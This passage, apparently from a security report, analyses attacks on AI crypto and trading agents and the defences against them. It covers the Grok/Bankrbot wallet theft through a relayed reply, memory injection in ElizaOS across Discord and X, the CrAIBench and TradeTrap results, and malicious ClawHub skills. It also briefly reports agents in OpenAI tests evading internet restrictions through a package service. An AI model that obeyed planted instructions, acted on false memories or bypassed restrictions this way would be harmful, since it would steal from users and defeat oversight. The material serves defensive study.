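The researchers considered removing the agent's ability to send funds, which would have stopped the attack but also prevented much of the agent's useful work. Instead, they changed the software that reads X to wrap outside text in tags marking it as data, and told the model to treat anything inside the tags as untrusted. This stopped the attack, but it is weak evidence that tags work in general, because the attacker's request did not try to evade them and the same researchers later defeated this defence through the agent's memory.

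### The theft from Grok's wallet

A much larger theft on 4 May 2026 also began with a public message. It involved two bots, Bankrbot and Grok. Bankrbot is run by Bankr, a service on the Base network, and lets people trade, transfer and launch tokens by writing to it in ordinary sentences. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions from its own account on X. The most complete report of the theft is CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026).

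Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. Grok therefore had a wallet, although nobody at xAI administered it. Before the theft, this wallet held a Bankr Club Membership token, which widened its permission to make transfers.

The sources differ on how the membership token got into the wallet. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker sent it as a gift, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) gives a similar account. CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker had identified it in the wallet. If it was a gift, Bankr's design let a stranger raise the wallet's permissions, because anyone can send a token to a public address.

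The attacker then posted a disguised message, which Grok turned into plain text in a public reply. The reply tagged Bankrbot and included a request to transfer tokens. Bankrbot treated this as a command from the account that controlled the wallet and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB, a token on Base. CryptoSlate valued the tokens at between $155,000 and $200,000, and BeInCrypto at about $174,000. The transfer is on the public ledger, but the original message was no longer online when CryptoSlate investigated, so its exact contents are less certain.

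The attacker quickly sold the tokens. Bankr developer 0xDeployer later said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. According to CryptoSlate, the attacker kept some DRB as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, called the case outright theft and said the attacker had offered the 80% only after the community obtained his personal details. Victims may not recover their funds from an attacker who is harder to identify.

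An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored every reply from Grok so that one language model could not pass instructions to another. The developers left this protection out when they rewrote the agent, but have since added a stronger block on Grok's account. Owners can also stop Bankr from acting on X replies and restrict what their API keys may do.

### The breach of 14 wallets

On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its users' wallets. It suspended transactions and promised to repay the losses. The Cryptonomist (2026) put the total loss at $150,000 and The Merkle (2026) at $170,000 or more. Bitcoinist (2026) reported that some users had lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet. Addresses linked to the attacker held $440,000, but some of that money may have come from elsewhere.

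Several reports described the breach as another attack through Grok, citing Yu Xian of the blockchain security firm SlowMist. Yu's post, reproduced in The Merkle, attributes this explanation to a reply by Bankrbot. Yu added only that the attack seemed to be aimed at Grok and Bankrbot. A chatbot's account of its own breach is poor evidence, since a model can produce a plausible explanation without having seen any record of what happened. Bankrbot could have based its explanation on news of the earlier theft.

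Other details suggest stolen keys. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, lost ether but kept his other tokens, and said there was no sign of anyone else logging in to his Bankr account. Bitcoinist inferred that the attacker had obtained private keys some other way. Bankr warned that the attacker might have a private key or a seed phrase, the list of words from which a wallet derives its keys. It told victims to create new wallets on a clean device and check for malware. This advice fits stolen keys better, since new keys would not stop a bot from obeying the wrong commands, but Bankr may have been covering every possibility.

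The explanation involving Grok also doesn't account for the thefts from other wallets. Bankr ties each wallet to its own X account, so a reply from Grok should have affected only Grok's wallet. A flaw in that link could explain the other thefts, but none of these reports identifies one. Until better evidence appears, the breach should not count as a confirmed case of prompt injection.

### Prompt injection or a confused deputy

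The cause of the 4 May theft is much clearer, but people can still disagree about what kind of failure it was. Bankr called it prompt injection. It also fits the older computer security concept of a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) puts it this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." For example, a payments program with permission to pay suppliers might pay a thief because it accepts whatever account number appears on an invoice, even though nobody has broken into the program or changed its permissions.

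The incident can be classed as prompt injection because Grok read a stranger's text and published a payment order that nobody responsible for the account had wanted. Without that reply, Bankrbot would have had nothing to act on. On this reading, the fix belongs in Grok, and xAI could train the model not to write payment orders for strangers or check its replies for text that other bots might treat as commands.

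It is unclear which of its own instructions Grok violated, if any. People often ask chatbots to decode or translate text, and the result is harmless unless another program executes it as a command. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly might still have translated the message, because translating a message does not require following the instructions in it.

The argument that this was a confused deputy problem starts with Bankrbot. Bankr says it does not hold the wallet's keys, but BeInCrypto reports that it signed and broadcast the transfer, so its software had signing authority in practice. Bankrbot seems to have parsed the reply correctly, as a payment order from the account that controlled the wallet. Its mistake was to treat everything the account published as its owner's wishes, which is unsafe when the account replies to strangers all day.

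On this reading, Bankr should fix this with ordinary code that checks whether the account may order the payment to that recipient. Making Bankrbot's model better at separating instructions from data would not have helped, because Bankr meant the account's posts to be instructions. The old block on Grok's replies was a crude check of the right kind, and it would have worked whatever the attacker's message contained. But blocking one account leaves the same weakness in any other account that repeats what strangers write.

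The two readings describe different steps in the same attack. David C combines them by calling a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that a programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the risk that a model will be misled. In the theft from Grok's wallet, the confused-deputy reading is more useful because Bankr's code was the last thing that could have stopped the payment, and it could have done so without interpreting the message.

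A check on the payment can also stop mistakes. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compares the theft with the case of Lobstar Wilde, an agent that sent a stranger all of its roughly 52 million tokens, which its operator valued at about $450,000. The stranger had asked for 4 SOL (Solana's currency), worth about $320. Reports treated this as an error. A limit on the amount or the recipient could have stopped either payment without anyone needing to know why the agent made it.

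In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three widely used toolkits: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent may use, but none checked by default whether a particular call, with its amount and recipient, was allowed. In a demonstration with a simulated shop, Mellafe Zuvic supplied the output of a compromised model, a call to redirect the shop's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's standard code carried out the change, while an added check against a list of approved accounts refused it.

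### Why some agents resisted planted instructions

Planted instructions changed the decisions of Wang and Saxena's stock-trading agent in only 14% of runs, but a single plain request moved ether from the ElizaOS wallet. The agents had different capabilities and different instructions from their builders.

| | Stock-trading agent | ElizaOS agent | Bankrbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available actions | Buy, sell or hold one stock | Post, reply and transfer tokens | Trade, transfer and launch tokens |
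| Could it pay a stranger? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Its job | Follow a fixed trading policy | Engage with replies | Carry out written requests |
| Whose requests could cause a payment | Nobody's | Anyone who replied | The X account linked to the wallet |

The stock-trading agent's answer had fields for an action, a number of shares and two price limits. It had no field for a recipient, so even a successful injection could cause only a bad trade. The other two agents could name any address on the blockchain, and their software would send tokens there.

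The agents' goals also made a difference, because a request for a payment does not conflict with the job of a bot that carries out requests. The stock-trading agent's fixed goal protected it unevenly, though. Planted instructions never changed its decision on Apple, but they did in more than half of runs on Amazon and on the technology company Nebius. Instructions that claimed special authority worked best, with an average success rate of 22.8%.

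The wording of the tests probably lowered the 14% figure too. Mellafe Zuvic summarises separate experiments that compared crude planted instructions with ones presented as part of the user's task. With crude instructions, GLM-4.7 attempted a forbidden action in 28% of trials and Mistral Large in 3%. When the instructions were presented as part of the task, those shares rose to 100% and 46%. GPT-4o-mini, the model inside the stock-trading agent, also attempted the forbidden action in every trial where the instructions were presented this way. The test environment blocked the actions, so these figures count attempts rather than losses. Even so, they suggest that GPT-4o-mini would probably protect a wallet less well than the stock-trading results might suggest.

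### Training the model and marking the data

Better models resist more of these attacks. In the same experiments, 12 cheaper models attempted the forbidden action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted it, but some other leading models often did. However, Wang and Saxena point out that people who trade on news have reasons to choose small models, which answer faster and cost less per decision.

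A low success rate is less reassuring when the attacker can keep trying. Suppose training reduces the chance of success to 1% per message, and each attempt is independent. Over 100 messages the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one message will probably resist a close copy, but attackers also learn from their failures, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. David C recommends recording failed tool calls because they may reveal an attacker who is still practising.

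Marking outside text as data, as Patlan and colleagues did, takes little effort and makes injection harder. David C cites Microsoft research that found several ways of marking it helpful. He is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have defeated both explicit markers and detectors that look for instructions inside data. It also warns against relying on a second language model as a guard, because text can mislead the guard too, and an attacker can combine separate deceptions for the two models.

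### Keeping untrusted text away from payments

A model may follow a planted instruction despite its training, so a safer design keeps the instruction from reaching any component that can spend money. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Since a stranger on X has no right to spend the owner's money, a model that reads strangers' posts should have no access to the wallet.

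A builder could apply this rule to a trading agent by dividing the work between two models. The first reads posts and headlines but has no tools. It may return only a number between −1 and 1 for how favourable the news is, and ordinary code rejects any other answer. The second model controls the trades and receives the number, the prices and the owner's instructions, but never the posts. An order to pay the attacker cannot reach the second model, because the number cannot contain an address. The attacker can still push the number to −1 and perhaps cause a sale, so the agent is as exposed to false news as before. The second model also lacks detail that may matter, such as which exchange has stopped withdrawals.

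CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is more flexible. A model writes a plan, and a separate program executes it while enforcing a security policy. For a trading agent, the plan might be to read the news, score it and sell half of the ether if the score falls below a set level. Text in the news could then affect the score but not add a payment to the plan.

Information-flow control is another way to let an agent read outside text safely. The software labels each piece of data with its source and carries the labels along as the agent works. A rule could then forbid any payment whose recipient came from a public post. In an ordinary program the software can trace where the recipient came from. When a model reads the owner's address book and a stranger's post together, nobody can reliably tell which of them influenced its answer, so the software has to give the answer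 the labels of everything the model read:

L(answer) = L(input₁) ∪ L(input₂) ∪ … ∪ L(inputₙ)

After a few steps, almost everything carries the label "public post", and the rule blocks the owner's payments too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion and treats it as an unsolved research problem. The owner can approve exceptions, but frequent requests make the agent less autonomous, and people may start approving them without reading them.

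All these designs work only if they check every route to the protected action. The same paper discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal tests with some safeguards switched off, bypassed restrictions on internet access and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The restrictions covered direct connections, but a shared service for downloading software packages acted as a confused deputy and would make outside requests on the agents' behalf. A wallet could have a similar gap if its software checked every transfer but let the agent grant spending approvals, because a contract with an approval can take the tokens later.

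Separating the part of an agent that reads public text from the part that controls the wallet suits an agent that uses the text as evidence, but not a service like Bankr, whose users give payment orders in public posts. Such a service could treat each post as a draft and ask the user to confirm the payment somewhere that strangers and chatbots cannot write, though this would be less convenient. Bankr goes further with an option to ignore commands in X replies altogether. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of a language model.

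## Corrupted memory and account records

In memory injection, an attacker places a false record among the past conversations and trades that an agent consults before making later decisions. Ordinary prompt injection takes effect while the planted text is in the model's context, whereas a false record can sit unused for weeks and then redirect a payment that someone else has requested. An investigator who reads the conversation containing that request will find a legitimate user's instruction followed by a payment to the wrong address.

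The two attacks overlap because attackers often use a planted instruction to get the false record into memory. An operator who finds the record can end the attack by deleting it, unless the agent has already copied it into later summaries.

### Two routes into memory

An attacker with write access to the database can edit the records directly. A careless permission setting, a break-in or a dishonest employee might provide that access, and Patlan and colleagues note that many ElizaOS bots keep their memory on online storage services. They tested this attack on an ElizaOS add-on for the Cosmos group of blockchains. They inserted a false rule about future transfers, and when a user asked the agent to pay a named recipient, it paid the researchers' address instead. Although this was on a test network, it shows that an intruder who can change the agent's memory may be able to take money without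 having the private key.

On the indirect route, the attacker only sends a message, and the agent's own software files it. If the software saves everything, the stored history h grows with each exchange:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (message, reply)

An attacker's text first reaches the model as a message from a stranger. When it is later retrieved from memory, it looks like part of the agent's own history and so appears more trustworthy.

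### From Discord to X

Patlan and colleagues used the indirect route to carry an attack from one platform to another. In the version of ElizaOS they tested in 2025, all of an agent's users and platforms shared one history. On Discord, they sent the agent a message containing a fake record of earlier exchanges in which transfers went to their own address. The message ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only that question but saved the whole message.

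Another user then asked the agent on X to transfer some ether. The software retrieved the shared history, the model took the recipient's address from the invented record, and the wallet sent the ether to the researchers, again on a test network. The researchers document a successful transaction but do not report how often the attack failed.

The tags that had stopped the earlier attack through a public reply did not stop this one. Even an accurate history could weaken the tags. When the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, none of the prompt-based defences on X blocked a malicious request, apparently because the model treated the new transfer as a continuation of the earlier activity.

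In Tech Brew's *AI agents may be vulnerable to financial attacks* (2025), ElizaOS's creator, Shaw Walters, responded that administrators can require validation and authentication before an agent pays anyone. Atharv Patlan answered in the same article that limits based on a user's role would not help, because the false memory redirects transfers that the administrator requests. Patlan is right about checks on the requester, but a check on the recipient would work better, since ordinary code could compare the address in the transaction with the one in the administrator's request.

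### CrAIBench

Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench to measure how often such attacks succeed. It has 166 simulated blockchain tasks and 685 attack cases in three environments. Most tasks take several steps, such as checking a price and then placing an order.

| Environment | Typical actions | Tasks | Attack cases | Style of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Transfer tokens, move them between blockchains, lock them up for rewards | 32 | 64 | Blunt, written for one task |
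| Trading | Trade, place orders, supply liquidity | 94 | 470 | Persuasive, plausible for many tasks |
| DAO/NFT | Vote in organisations run on a blockchain, create unique digital tokens | 40 | 151 | The most manipulative |

An attack succeeded if the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as buying a different token, changing a vote or repeating a request with altered details. The main experiment used the 135 multi-step tasks and their 564 attack cases to compare false memories with instructions planted in the data that the agent's tools returned. Both types of attack used the same core text.

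The researchers ran every case with three system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The default prompt had no special warning, the secure prompt included a warning about risky content in memory and tool replies, and the confirmation prompt required the agent to get the user's explicit approval before any transaction. All three also marked retrieved text as data.

Pooled over the environments and prompts, the results for the four models were:

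| Model | Prompt injection | Memory injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.2% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 33.8% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.4% | 55.1% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest model tested, almost always resisted planted instructions but followed false memories 55.1% of the time on average. The rate was 75% with the default prompt, 51% with the secure prompt and 40% with the confirmation prompt.

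Pooling the four models shows how much protection the prompts gave and what they cost:

| System prompt | Prompt injection | Memory injection | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 52.5% | 85.3% | 87% |
| Secure | 25.4% | 70.9% | 87% |
| Confirmation | 9.2% | 48.8% | 35% |

With the confirmation prompt, GPT-4o-mini completed only 2 of the 78 ordinary trading tasks, compared with 68 under the default prompt (last column). This is probably because it stopped to ask and the simulation had no user to answer. Some of the drop in successful attacks must therefore come from agents that did nothing, which makes the prompt look like a better defence than it is. The owner may also fail to notice the problem when asked. According to d'Oleire Uquillas, in *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, an agent with a corrupted memory would ask for permission and still offer the attacker's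 address as the default.

The gap between the two kinds of attack partly reflects how the researchers presented them. They placed the false memories next to the user's request and the planted instructions in tool replies, which developers train models to trust less. However, they surrounded the planted instructions with more persuasive text, including the user's name, and gave the false memories only a neutral introduction. Many real agents insert memory next to the user's request, so the comparison fairly represents those designs. It does not show that models trust memory more than tool replies regardless of where the memory appears.

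CrAIBench also starts with the false record already in memory and retrieved by the agent. Its attack success rates therefore leave out the chance that the software would never have saved the record or would have retrieved others instead.

### Training a model to doubt its memory

Further training protected an agent far better than prompts did. Patlan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, on 3,000 ordinary requests and 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added. Each example included a short piece of reasoning written by GPT-4o. Of 121 memory attacks, 103 (85.1%) succeeded before the training and 2 (1.7%) succeeded after it. The agent correctly did what the user wanted in 85.1% of cases, up from 44.6%, and its performance without an attack improved slightly.

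The test covered only one fairly small model and 31 single-step tasks. In a longer task, a false memory has more chances to influence the agent, and the agent has more legitimate reasons to consult its history. The training examples also contained the same general kind of attack as the test. An attacker who knew about the training could try a different kind, against which the protection was not tested.

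### Models of 2026

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of CrAIBench on newer models. Several 2026 studies test false memories in other settings, and their results vary widely between models. In the memory tests of *AgentCanary* (2026), where higher scores are better, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.9 overall, compared with 63.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 63.6 for GPT-5.4.

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted harmful rules in the memory files of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and ran each attack ten times per model.

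| Planted rule | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add code that reveals a private login key | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Install an outdated package with known flaws | 10 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Recommend a particular credit card | 1 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never carried out the plainly malicious rule, but both usually installed the flawed package. GPT-5.2's result of zero is less reassuring than it looks, because the model accepted the installation rule as legitimate, copied it into a more trusted file and told the user to do the installing. A false memory that the owner favours a certain token is more like the credit-card rule than the theft of a key, and GPT-5.5 obeyed the credit-card rule every time.

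Opus 4.7 ignored the false credit-card rule and recommended deleting it, but in a longer version of the test, the rule was still in the file at the end of nine out of ten runs. If the owner later switched to a cheaper model, that model might obey the rule.

Gadgil and colleagues also found in informal trials that outside text rarely got these agents to change their own memory files. ElizaOS saved whole messages automatically, which made attacks much easier. Agents that choose what to remember have another chance to reject a false record, though they do not always do so.

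*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after an agent accepts a false rule. In its main example, an imported note leads an agent to name the wrong payee in future expense summaries, and the agent still names that payee in a new session after someone removes the note. Across four combinations of agent and model, rules planted in outside content changed 59% to 76% of the later decisions they targeted. In 56% of cases on average, the agent also finished the user's task without any odd behaviour that might have alerted anyone.

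These rates count only cases in which the agent had saved the rule, and the first task explicitly asked it to adopt a working convention. The tasks were office work and did not involve wallets. Even so, the results suggest that an operator cannot rely on failed tasks or strange behaviour as a warning sign.

### TradeTrap's tests on stock-trading agents

A false record of what an agent owns can cause damage even if it contains no instructions. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, December 2025) tested this and four other attacks by replaying the US stock market of October 2025 to trading agents. Each agent started with $5,000 and could trade about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index. Adaptive agents chose their own tools and steps, while procedural agents followed a fixed order of analysis, decision and trade.

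The table gives the return over the month with and without each attack.

| Attack | Adaptive, clean | Adaptive, attacked | Procedural, clean | Procedural, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 11.59% | 5.26% | Not reported | 5.83% |
| Altered prompt | 7.81% | 0.89% | 0.91% | 0.57% |
| False position records | 7.81% | 1.88% | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| False position readings | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |

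In the fake-news test, the clean adaptive agent had access to real news, which had raised its return from 7.81%. Yan and colleagues give no clean result for the procedural agent with news, so its 5.83% return under fake news cannot show whether the fake news helped or hurt. They describe the agent as fairly robust to fake news because that return was close to the clean baseline, but the clean procedural agents in the other tests earned less than 1%.

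The researchers altered the prompt by editing the agents' standing instructions to reverse buy and sell signals. The adaptive agent made 391 trades instead of 47 and at one point held almost its entire portfolio in a single stock. The procedural agent's result differed by only about $17 on $5,000, which could easily be chance.

To create the false position records, they added invented trades to the agent's portfolio file, making it look as if the agent had sold its holdings and bought other stocks. Both types of agent earned less, though no single trade would have looked alarming.

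The last row is the most extreme. Yan and colleagues define state tampering as falsifying the feedback an agent gets after it trades, including order confirmations and cash balances. The experiment falsified only the reported number of shares the agent held, so it is not a full test of false trade confirmations. The adaptive agent's account always showed no shares of one stock, and the agent kept buying it. The stock rose that month, so the attack increased the agent's return, but in a falling market the same behaviour would have lost money.

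The procedural agent always saw that it held some shares and kept selling them. The simulation allowed short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The agent built up a very large short position while prices rose, and its $5,000 shrank to $1,929. An agent that borrows tokens or trades perpetuals could make the same mistake, but one trading in an ordinary liquidity pool could not, because a pool will not accept tokens the seller does not have.

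The fifth attack, a hijacked tool, has no return figure comparable with the others. A false data server worked normally until 22 October, then reported that Apple and Microsoft shares had fallen by about 60%. The adaptive agent bought both, then sold everything the next day when the server reported a recovery. On the third day the agent wrongly counted nine Apple shares as still in its account, an error that nobody had planted.

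TradeTrap left out fees and slippage, which matters most for attacks that cause extra trading. If each of the 391 trades had moved a tenth of the portfolio through a pool with a 0.3% fee, fees would have totalled almost 12% of the portfolio's value, compared with 1.4% for 47 trades. TradeTrap does not name the language model it used, and its test covered one month of rising prices, so it does not show how the agents would do in a falling market. The results show which kinds of false record can influence an agent's trading, but the percentages are not a reliable estimate of likely losses.

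### Separate memories and records of origin

Giving each user a separate memory would have stopped the attack from Discord, because the agent would never have retrieved the first user's message when handling the second user's request. However, separate memories also prevent the agent from applying what it learns from one user to another. They do little to protect an agent that has a single owner and reads public posts, since a false record from a post would go into the owner's memory.

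Such an agent must be able to trace each memory to its source. Mao and colleagues propose tagging every record with its source, its time and a fingerprint of the text that produced it. A separate program could then refuse records from untrusted sources or stop them from supplying a payment address. They also suggest expiry dates, so that the agent has to look up risk limits and market conditions again before an important decision if its records are old. A summary has to keep the tag of the least trusted record used to produce it, as in information-flow control.

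An agent can also hold back doubtful records. Wang and Saxena recommend quarantining them outside the main memory until they pass a fresh check, and would never let a single event create a lasting instruction. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a stricter design in which trusted memory holds only structured entries with little authority, and software outside the model decides what enters it. A trading agent's entries might contain a token's contract address, an amount, a price and a transaction number, with no room for a sentence about future payments. The agent would lose useful notes that do not fit these fields.

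*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving more memories improves an agent's performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. The study also found that existing defences against prompt injection do not fully protect against memory attacks.

### Integrity checks

An integrity check shows whether someone has changed a record since the agent saved it. The software can calculate a short code for each record from the record itself, the previous code and a secret key:

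codeᵢ = MAC(key, recordᵢ, codeᵢ₋₁)

Someone who edits the database without the key cannot produce the right message authentication code (MAC) for the altered record, and removing a record from the middle breaks the chain. To detect the removal of the newest records, the software must also keep a copy of the latest MAC elsewhere.

This check would catch the edit to the Cosmos agent's database, unless the intruder also had the key. It would miss the attack from Discord because it only verifies that a record has not changed since it was saved, not that the record was true. The agent's own software saved the Discord message and would have given it a valid code.

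### Reconciling records with the blockchain

A DeFi agent can compare its account records with the public ledger before each trade. For every token, ordinary code can calculate what the balance should be:

expected balance = last confirmed balance + received − sent − fees

If the balance on the ledger differs from the one in the agent's memory, the agent should stop trading until a person or a program explains the difference. The code should also match each remembered trade to a transaction and look up any open spending approvals. It has to allow for pending transactions and unwanted tokens sent by strangers, since otherwise anyone could stop the agent by sending it tokens.

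The agent must get its balance from a source the attacker does not control. In TradeTrap's worst case, the trading log itself stayed correct, but the agent read its holdings through an altered interface. An owner can run a computer that keeps its own copy of the ledger, or compare the balances reported by two independent providers.

| False or missing record | Can the ledger expose it? |
|---|---|
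| The agent holds 10 ether when it holds 4 | Yes, the balance differs |
| A trade took place when it did not | Yes, there is no matching transaction |
| A failed order succeeded | Yes, the transaction failed or is missing |
| The agent has money in an account at an exchange | No, the exchange keeps that record privately |
| The owner prefers a certain token or has raised a risk limit | No, unless a smart contract stores the setting |
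| A certain address belongs to the owner's supplier | Usually not, because addresses carry no reliable names |

Even a correct balance can mislead an agent that has lost its record of how it got the tokens. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the agent's owner, pashpashpash, gives this as the cause of Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift in February 2026. The agent's session had crashed, and a new one recovered its habits from old conversations but not the fact that someone had given it 52 million tokens. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance, and mistook the entire holding for the new purchase. ForkLog valued the gift at about $250,000, well below the owner's figure. Checking the balance against the ledger would only have confirmed the 52 million, but comparing the balances before and after the purchase would have shown how few of the tokens were new.

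Reconciliation is weakest against the false memory that Patlan and colleagues planted. Every balance was correct before the redirected transfer, and afterwards the ledger showed a valid payment that the agent had initiated. An address is not necessarily safe because it appears in a wallet's genuine transaction history, since anyone can add a lookalike of a familiar address by sending the wallet a tiny payment from it. The agent should take the recipient from the owner's current request or from a list of approved addresses that it cannot edit.

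## Compromised skills, tools and model routers

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker compromises something the victim installs or relies on. False posts and planted memories work only if they mislead the model, but a supply-chain attack often doesn't need to, because the malicious code may be able to read the wallet's private key or change a payment after the model has chosen the right one. One compromised component can also affect every agent that uses it.

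### What each supplier can read and change

| Supplier | What it can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Code package | Any file or secret open to the agent's own program | Anything that program does, including the recipient of a payment |
| Skill | The same, if it contains code | The same, plus the agent's instructions |
| MCP server | What the agent sends it; local files too, if it runs on the owner's computer | Tool descriptions and results |
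| Data provider | Which tokens the agent asks about, and when | Prices, balances and news |
| Model router | The whole prompt and reply, with any secrets in them | The prompt, the choice of model, the reply and the tool call |
| The model itself | The whole prompt, if another company runs the model | The decision |

What a tool can access depends heavily on where its code runs. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool does not automatically see the user's request or the agent's earlier steps. But a tool installed on the owner's computer inherits the agent's access to files, including the agent's memory and stored credentials.

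A remote tool receives only what the agent sends, but an attacker can influence what the agent sends. *ContextLeak* (2026) describes tools designed to make an agent choose them and include its working context in the call. The attacker does not need to know which language model the agent uses. Attackers can also hide instructions in a tool's description or usage examples, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025). Because the model reads tool descriptions when deciding which tool to use, these instructions can influence an agent even if it never calls the tool.

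A dishonest data provider can report a crash that never happened, as TradeTrap's hijacked server did. The model can also be malicious. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) notes that someone can fine-tune a finished model to give harmful answers to chosen prompts. An owner who downloads such a model gets a backdoor without ever handling poisoned data.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

The best-documented attacks on these suppliers took place on ClawHub, the skill marketplace for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that runs on a user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps. In early 2026, anyone who had held an account on the code-sharing site GitHub for at least a week could publish a skill on ClawHub. According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy's response team (Antiy CERT), the first malicious skill appeared on 27 January 2026, disguised as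 a trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket. Mass uploads began four days later.

The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to come from a single campaign. Nearly half posed as tools for crypto users, such as wallet trackers, Polymarket bots and Ethereum transaction-fee monitors. The others imitated YouTube tools, automatic updaters and office software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* overstates the share of crypto-trading tools by describing the whole set that way.

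Most of these skills relied on the user to install the malware. Their documentation ran to hundreds of lines and looked professional, but it listed a helper program as a prerequisite, and that program was malware that steals credentials. Windows users downloaded it in a password-protected archive, and Mac users ran a terminal command that fetched it from the attacker's server. Koi identified the Mac version as Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, server login keys, and data from more than 60 cryptocurrency wallets.

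The trick did not depend on a flaw in OpenClaw. Antiy CERT suggests it worked because people who set up AI tools are used to installing extra components and no longer find such requests suspicious. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which presents a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, found a fake prerequisite in 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub.

A few skills worked without such help. Two Polymarket skills contained a working market search, but running it also gave the attacker remote control of the computer. A weather skill sent the attacker the file where OpenClaw stored its API keys.

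The number of victims is unknown. Skills from the account hightower6eu had almost 7,000 downloads, and 60 skills from another account had 14,285. But a download does not prove that anyone ran the malware, and download counts are easy to inflate, as a security researcher had already shown with a demonstration skill. None of these reports estimates how much money the thieves took.

### Why the counts differ

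Investigators counted the malicious skills at different times and in different ways. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) counted skills by publisher and found 386. Koc's *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) used ClawHub's own screening verdicts.

| Malicious skills | Date in 2026 | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 341 of 2,857 | 1 February | Koi | Every skill then on ClawHub |
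| 386 | 2–3 February | OpenSourceMalware | All skills from seven accounts, including three marked as harmless |
| 1,184 | 5 February | Antiy CERT | Packages in ClawHub's whole upload history |
| 824 of over 10,700 | 16 February | Koi | Continued scanning of the growing marketplace |
| 206 of 67,453 | June | Koc | Latest public versions with a malicious verdict |

Antiy CERT's figure is the highest because it includes packages that ClawHub had already removed. It also appears to count many skills more than once. Antiy CERT attributed 677 packages to hightower6eu and 390 to a second account, while *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 354 and 198 malicious skills from the same two accounts. Antiy CERT's count is almost double for both accounts, which suggests that it counted separate versions or repeated uploads.

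The share of malicious skills fell from 12% in Koi's first count to 0.3% in Koc's. ClawHub removed skills and grew very quickly, and Koc's figure covers only what the screening recognised. *From Instructions to Exploits* examined 66,157 skills and confirmed 627 (0.9%) as malicious, but found only 23 of them still identifiable on ClawHub on 15 July. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats Cisco's estimate that over 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of the registry. But 800 is under 8% of Koi's total of 10,700 skills, so the estimate may combine a later count of malicious skills with an earlier count of all skills in the marketplace.

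*ClawdPwned*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, found a much smaller share of malicious skills than Koi's 12%. It assessed 2,556 skills against a standard list of security risks for language-model applications and judged 49 of them, or 1.9%, likely to be malicious. Timing could explain much of the difference, because the study may have collected its sample before most of the mass upload that began on 31 January. That upload added hundreds of skills, and the study's sample was about 300 skills smaller than Koi's. The accounts it names also include two from the first, smaller wave.

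The attacks in the 49 skills went beyond fake prerequisites. One skill collected full credit-card details and made purchases by itself, another extracted wallet private keys, and a third planted the attacker's text in the agent's memory. According to the study, 92.4% of malicious skills disclosed sensitive information and 90.5% gave the agent excessive power to act. Neither percentage gives a whole number of skills out of 49, so they probably describe a different set.

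### Skills that passed the new screening

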